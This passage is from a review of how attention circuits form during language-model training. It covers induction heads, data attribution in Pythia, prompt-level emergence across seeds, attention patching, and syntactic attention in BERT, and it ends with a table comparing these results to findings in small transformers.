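The loss was already falling before the bump, so the bump does not mark the end of a plateau. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens behaves more like the loss curves of small transformers. It stays low, changes suddenly, and then settles at a new level.

Changes in the loss on single tokens show what the models had learned. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A model that copies whatever followed a token's last appearance should make this mistake, so the rise in loss on "Potter" is as good evidence of copying as the fall on "Dursleys".

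### Causal evidence in small models

The one-layer models had no bump, but a small change to the architecture gave them one. The researchers mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it:

new kⱼ = m · kⱼ + (1 − m) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own m between 0 and 1. This change lets a head match the current token against the token before each position without a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models improved sharply at using earlier text, and models with more layers improved sooner than usual. Mixed keys also copy the previous token forward, which may be why they helped more than the attention pattern alone, which Singh and colleagues supplied.

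The researchers also removed heads one at a time from finished models and earlier checkpoints. In small attention-only models, induction heads provided almost all of the ability to use earlier text, from the start of the bump to the end of training. Removing these heads also reduced that ability in small models with MLPs, but the size of the reduction is harder to interpret because an MLP may process a head's output further.

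The researchers did not run ablations on the full-scale models. Their evidence for these models is that induction heads and the improvement appeared together, in one training run per model and with about 15 snapshots of each large model. Two changes can easily fall between the same two snapshots without being simultaneous. They could also share a cause. The researchers suggest that models may be learning at this point to pass information from one attention layer to the next, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

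### Which training examples build induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to the training data. They retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, and saved checkpoints more often than the original developers had. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose an induction head and define a number f that measures how strongly it raises the score of the token it should copy.
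2. For each training example, estimate how f would change if the example counted slightly more. The estimate is −∇f · H⁻¹∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that example and H describes the curvature of the loss. The calculation uses only the weights of the chosen head.
3. Rank the examples from the period in which the head forms, roughly a million of them, and retrain the model with about a tenth removed or duplicated.

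Removing the most influential examples made the head form later or weakened it, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had almost no effect. The head eventually reached a similar strength either way, so the influential examples mainly affect when it forms.

Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and meaningless repeated strings. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that repetition within a sequence shortens the plateau in small transformers, although repeated text also gives a model more chances to benefit from copying.

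The experiment strengthens the case that induction heads help models with MLPs use earlier text. The model got worse at this when Chen and colleagues held back the induction head, and better when they helped the head form. But the researchers accept that there could be a hidden common cause, since repetitive examples could train other mechanisms too.

### Whether something in the data triggers the change

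Chen and colleagues divided training into intervals of 100 steps and found that the influential examples were spread evenly across them, even though the head's score rose sharply. They also replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later intervals. Both kinds of replacement raised the head's score more than random replacements did. So the sudden rise doesn't seem to require a special batch of data. Small transformers can likewise have a sudden drop in loss when every batch comes from the same distribution.

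But the even spread doesn't show that the head grew steadily. Chen and colleagues describe their algorithm as scoring all examples with one set of weights. Pythia's training text comes in random order, so influential examples would probably be spread evenly no matter how the head developed.

In another run, the researchers excluded a random 95% of the examples in the window from the gradient. The induction score still increased by what they call a "non-trivial" amount, though this doesn't show that the head formed as usual. They conclude that induction heads form once a model has processed enough tokens, and that influential examples reduce the number needed.

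A fixed number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. If it were, training on 5% of the examples would take 20 times as many steps. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts only about three times as many steps for a batch one-twentieth the size, and so about 15% as many tokens.

The timing also depended on model size. Chen and colleagues analysed a period that ends when the head's score is high enough for it to work. This was around step 2,000 in the smallest model and step 800 in the largest. Each Pythia training step covers 2.1 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048), so these points came after 4.2 and 1.7 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues had found no significant effect of model size, perhaps partly because they measured when the curve first bends.

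### Similar hidden states at the start of training

Gopalani and Hu found repetition and near-parallel hidden states on the plateau of small transformers, and they found both in language models too, but very early in training. They gave 100 school science questions to Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights, let each model generate eight tokens per question, and compared the last layer's hidden states at those eight positions.

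The average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 in the untrained models and rose above 0.9 in all four within a few training steps. For many questions, the models just repeated one token, such as a line break. Random sampling gave similar values to greedy decoding.

OLMo-2 7B, a language model from another developer, had a similarity of about 0.93 at step 150, its earliest available checkpoint, and about 0.43 at step 600, the next one. The collapse ended between these steps, but two checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether it ended gradually or suddenly.

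These results confirm that the collapse also happens outside artificial tasks, but they don't connect it to a loss plateau. The collapse could instead arise because a language model that has learned only how common each token is will make nearly the same prediction everywhere, so its hidden states are likely to be similar. Gopalani and Hu changed the attention maps during training only in small transformers, so we don't know whether better attention would end the collapse sooner in a language model.

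### Different seeds and different prompts

Induction heads appear early, but other abilities can take much longer. Baherwani and colleagues looked at when Pythia models first solve particular prompts, using five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size.

Each test consists of one prompt with one correct next token. An ability has *emerged* if the finished model gives that token the highest probability. The researchers then find the first checkpoint that does so and take the midpoint between it and the previous checkpoint as the time of emergence. They assume that a model keeps an ability once it has gained it, and report that this held in their tests.

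| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Finish the second copy of a string |
| In-context repetition | Complete "atten" with "tion" after an earlier "attention" |
| Pattern completion | Continue a numbered list |
| Indirect object identification | Work out which of two people, Mary or John, is receiving something |

Some of the smaller models never solved the copying prompt, depending on the random seed. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million solved it, but at different points in training. Larger models solved it sooner on average. In-context repetition emerged early even in small models, but indirect object identification was often still missing at the end of training, including in most models of around 124 million weights.

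Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger language models learn faster because they learn attention patterns more efficiently. In their small transformers, more attention heads made these patterns easier to learn, but Pythia models of different sizes differ in much more than their number of heads.

Different prompts for the same task emerged at different times, so a date of emergence applies to a particular prompt rather than to a general ability. The researchers suspect that a model learns how to copy separately from when to copy. To test this, they took pairs of copying prompts and compared the 16 heads that mattered most for each. In seven runs of the largest model, the overlap averaged 23% of all heads in the two sets, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. But it ranged from 7% to 46%, so in some runs the prompts shared few of their most important heads.

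Another experiment suggests that a circuit can exist before a model uses it on a given prompt. Baherwani and colleagues trained new models with 160 million weights on web text for 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and tested them every ten steps. None solved the copying prompt. When Chen and colleagues retrained the Pythia model of that size, an induction head formed by about step 800. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different training text, and Baherwani and colleagues think this difference may be why copying did not emerge.

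The experiment mainly studied the effect of training models on artificial data first. Some runs began with strings of matching brackets or with patterns generated by neural cellular automata, in which a neural network determines how the cells change. Both made in-context repetition emerge sooner on all four seeds, even counting the extra tokens. The effect on list completion was inconsistent. Runs varied too much for four seeds to show the size of either effect.

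### Attention maps from the next checkpoint

The probability of the correct token usually stayed very low until the checkpoint before emergence and then jumped. Baherwani and colleagues patched attention maps from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, and this alone produced most of the gain.

The recovery grew with the number of heads patched, up to the maximum of 16. On the copying prompt, the patched heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy. On the prompt with Mary and John, one head's attention moved from the wrong name to the right one. This change corrected an existing pattern, whereas the copying heads started from nearly uniform attention.

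The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect, but left out heads that increasingly attended to the first token from every position, a common pattern called an *attention sink*. Many of the excluded heads had a large effect in early checkpoints. The 16 heads are therefore the most effective among those whose change is easier to interpret, but not necessarily among all heads.

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning attention patterns is the bottleneck. Their evidence supports this only for the last step before emergence, because the other weights may have become ready to use the attention maps shortly before then. Gopalani and Hu's experiments with trained attention provide stronger evidence, because the value weights and the MLP started from scratch. A closer test in Pythia would insert the maps into much earlier checkpoints to see how far back they still help.

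The time between checkpoints also limits how well we can tell whether a change was abrupt. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) apart, which is almost the full width of the induction window. A probability that climbed steadily for 900 steps would look like a jump, and nobody could tell from these checkpoints whether attention or the output changed first. The probability of a single token avoids the artefacts of exact-match scores, but it can still rise steeply when the underlying score rises steadily.

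### Syntax in BERT

BERT provides a clearer drop in the loss itself. It is a masked language model, which means that it learns by filling in hidden words. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports that the loss of a standard 12-layer BERT fell steeply around steps 20,000 to 30,000 in all three seeds. Two changes came one after the other:

1. Some heads began to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured how well the attention maps reproduced the grammatical links in annotated sentences, and this score shot up at the start of the drop.
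2. The model then improved at recognising grammatical sentences. The test, called BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, and the model should give the acceptable one a higher score.

The loss kept falling steeply after the attention score levelled off. The new attention pattern therefore came before the grammatical ability, but not before the loss began to drop. The researchers dated each change by the point where its curve accelerated most, and the order was the same in all three runs.

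To test whether the attention pattern was necessary, they added a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ γ

For each pair of grammatically linked words, γ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | Accuracy on grammar test |
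|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With a constant penalty, neither change clearly occurred. This is stronger evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because the model could have learned another solution at any point during training. It partly did, since it scored above the 50% expected from guessing on the grammar test. However, the difference between 74% and 67% is only about twice its uncertainty, given standard errors of 2 and 3 percentage points. A penalty on attention between related words could also harm predictions for reasons unrelated to grammar.

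Rewarding syntactic attention lowered the loss early in training but raised it later. Unlike the moving-window sum, natural text requires many attention patterns, and pushing heads towards one of them leaves less capacity for the others.

The penalised model also improved suddenly at around step 6,000, before the usual drop. The researchers attribute this to another strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps gave a small advantage over ordinary training, which later faded. Lifting it during the sudden improvement gave the worst models, and lifting it much later prevented the usual jump in syntactic attention. Timing mattered similarly in Singh and colleagues' experiments on competing strategies.

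### How far the small-model findings carry over

| Finding in small transformers | Closest evidence in language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New attention patterns accompany a sudden improvement | Induction heads, syntax in BERT and single prompts in Pythia | Confirmed, within the spacing of the checkpoints |
| The seed affects when a model learns something | Ten seeds for each size of Pythia | Confirmed for single prompts |
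| Repetitive sequences speed up the learning of attention | Removing and duplicating training examples | Confirmed for induction heads, up to 160 million weights |
| Making one part of a circuit easy brings the drop forward | Mixed keys, which bring the induction bump forward | Analogue, because the architecture changed |
| Supplying the right attention map removes the plateau | Attention maps patched in from the next checkpoint | Analogue, because the rest of the model was already trained |
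| Hidden states become nearly parallel on the plateau | High similarity early in Pythia and OLMo-2 | Analogue, because no plateau is involved |
| The height of a plateau identifies a partial solution | None, since the loss floor of ordinary text is unknown | Untested |
| Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau | None in these experiments | Untested |

Hidden progress before a drop is harder to establish. In Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, previous-token attention began to rise thousands of steps before induction heads formed. It is unclear from the studies of larger models whether the same happens in them. Finding out would require frequent checkpoints, several seeds and separate measurements of each part of the circuit. Chen and colleagues saved enough checkpoints to follow individual heads. But in their model with 160 million weights, changing the training data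 caused one head to lose its induction behaviour, and others seemed to take over. Following a single head could therefore give the wrong date for when the circuit formed, even with a checkpoint at every step.
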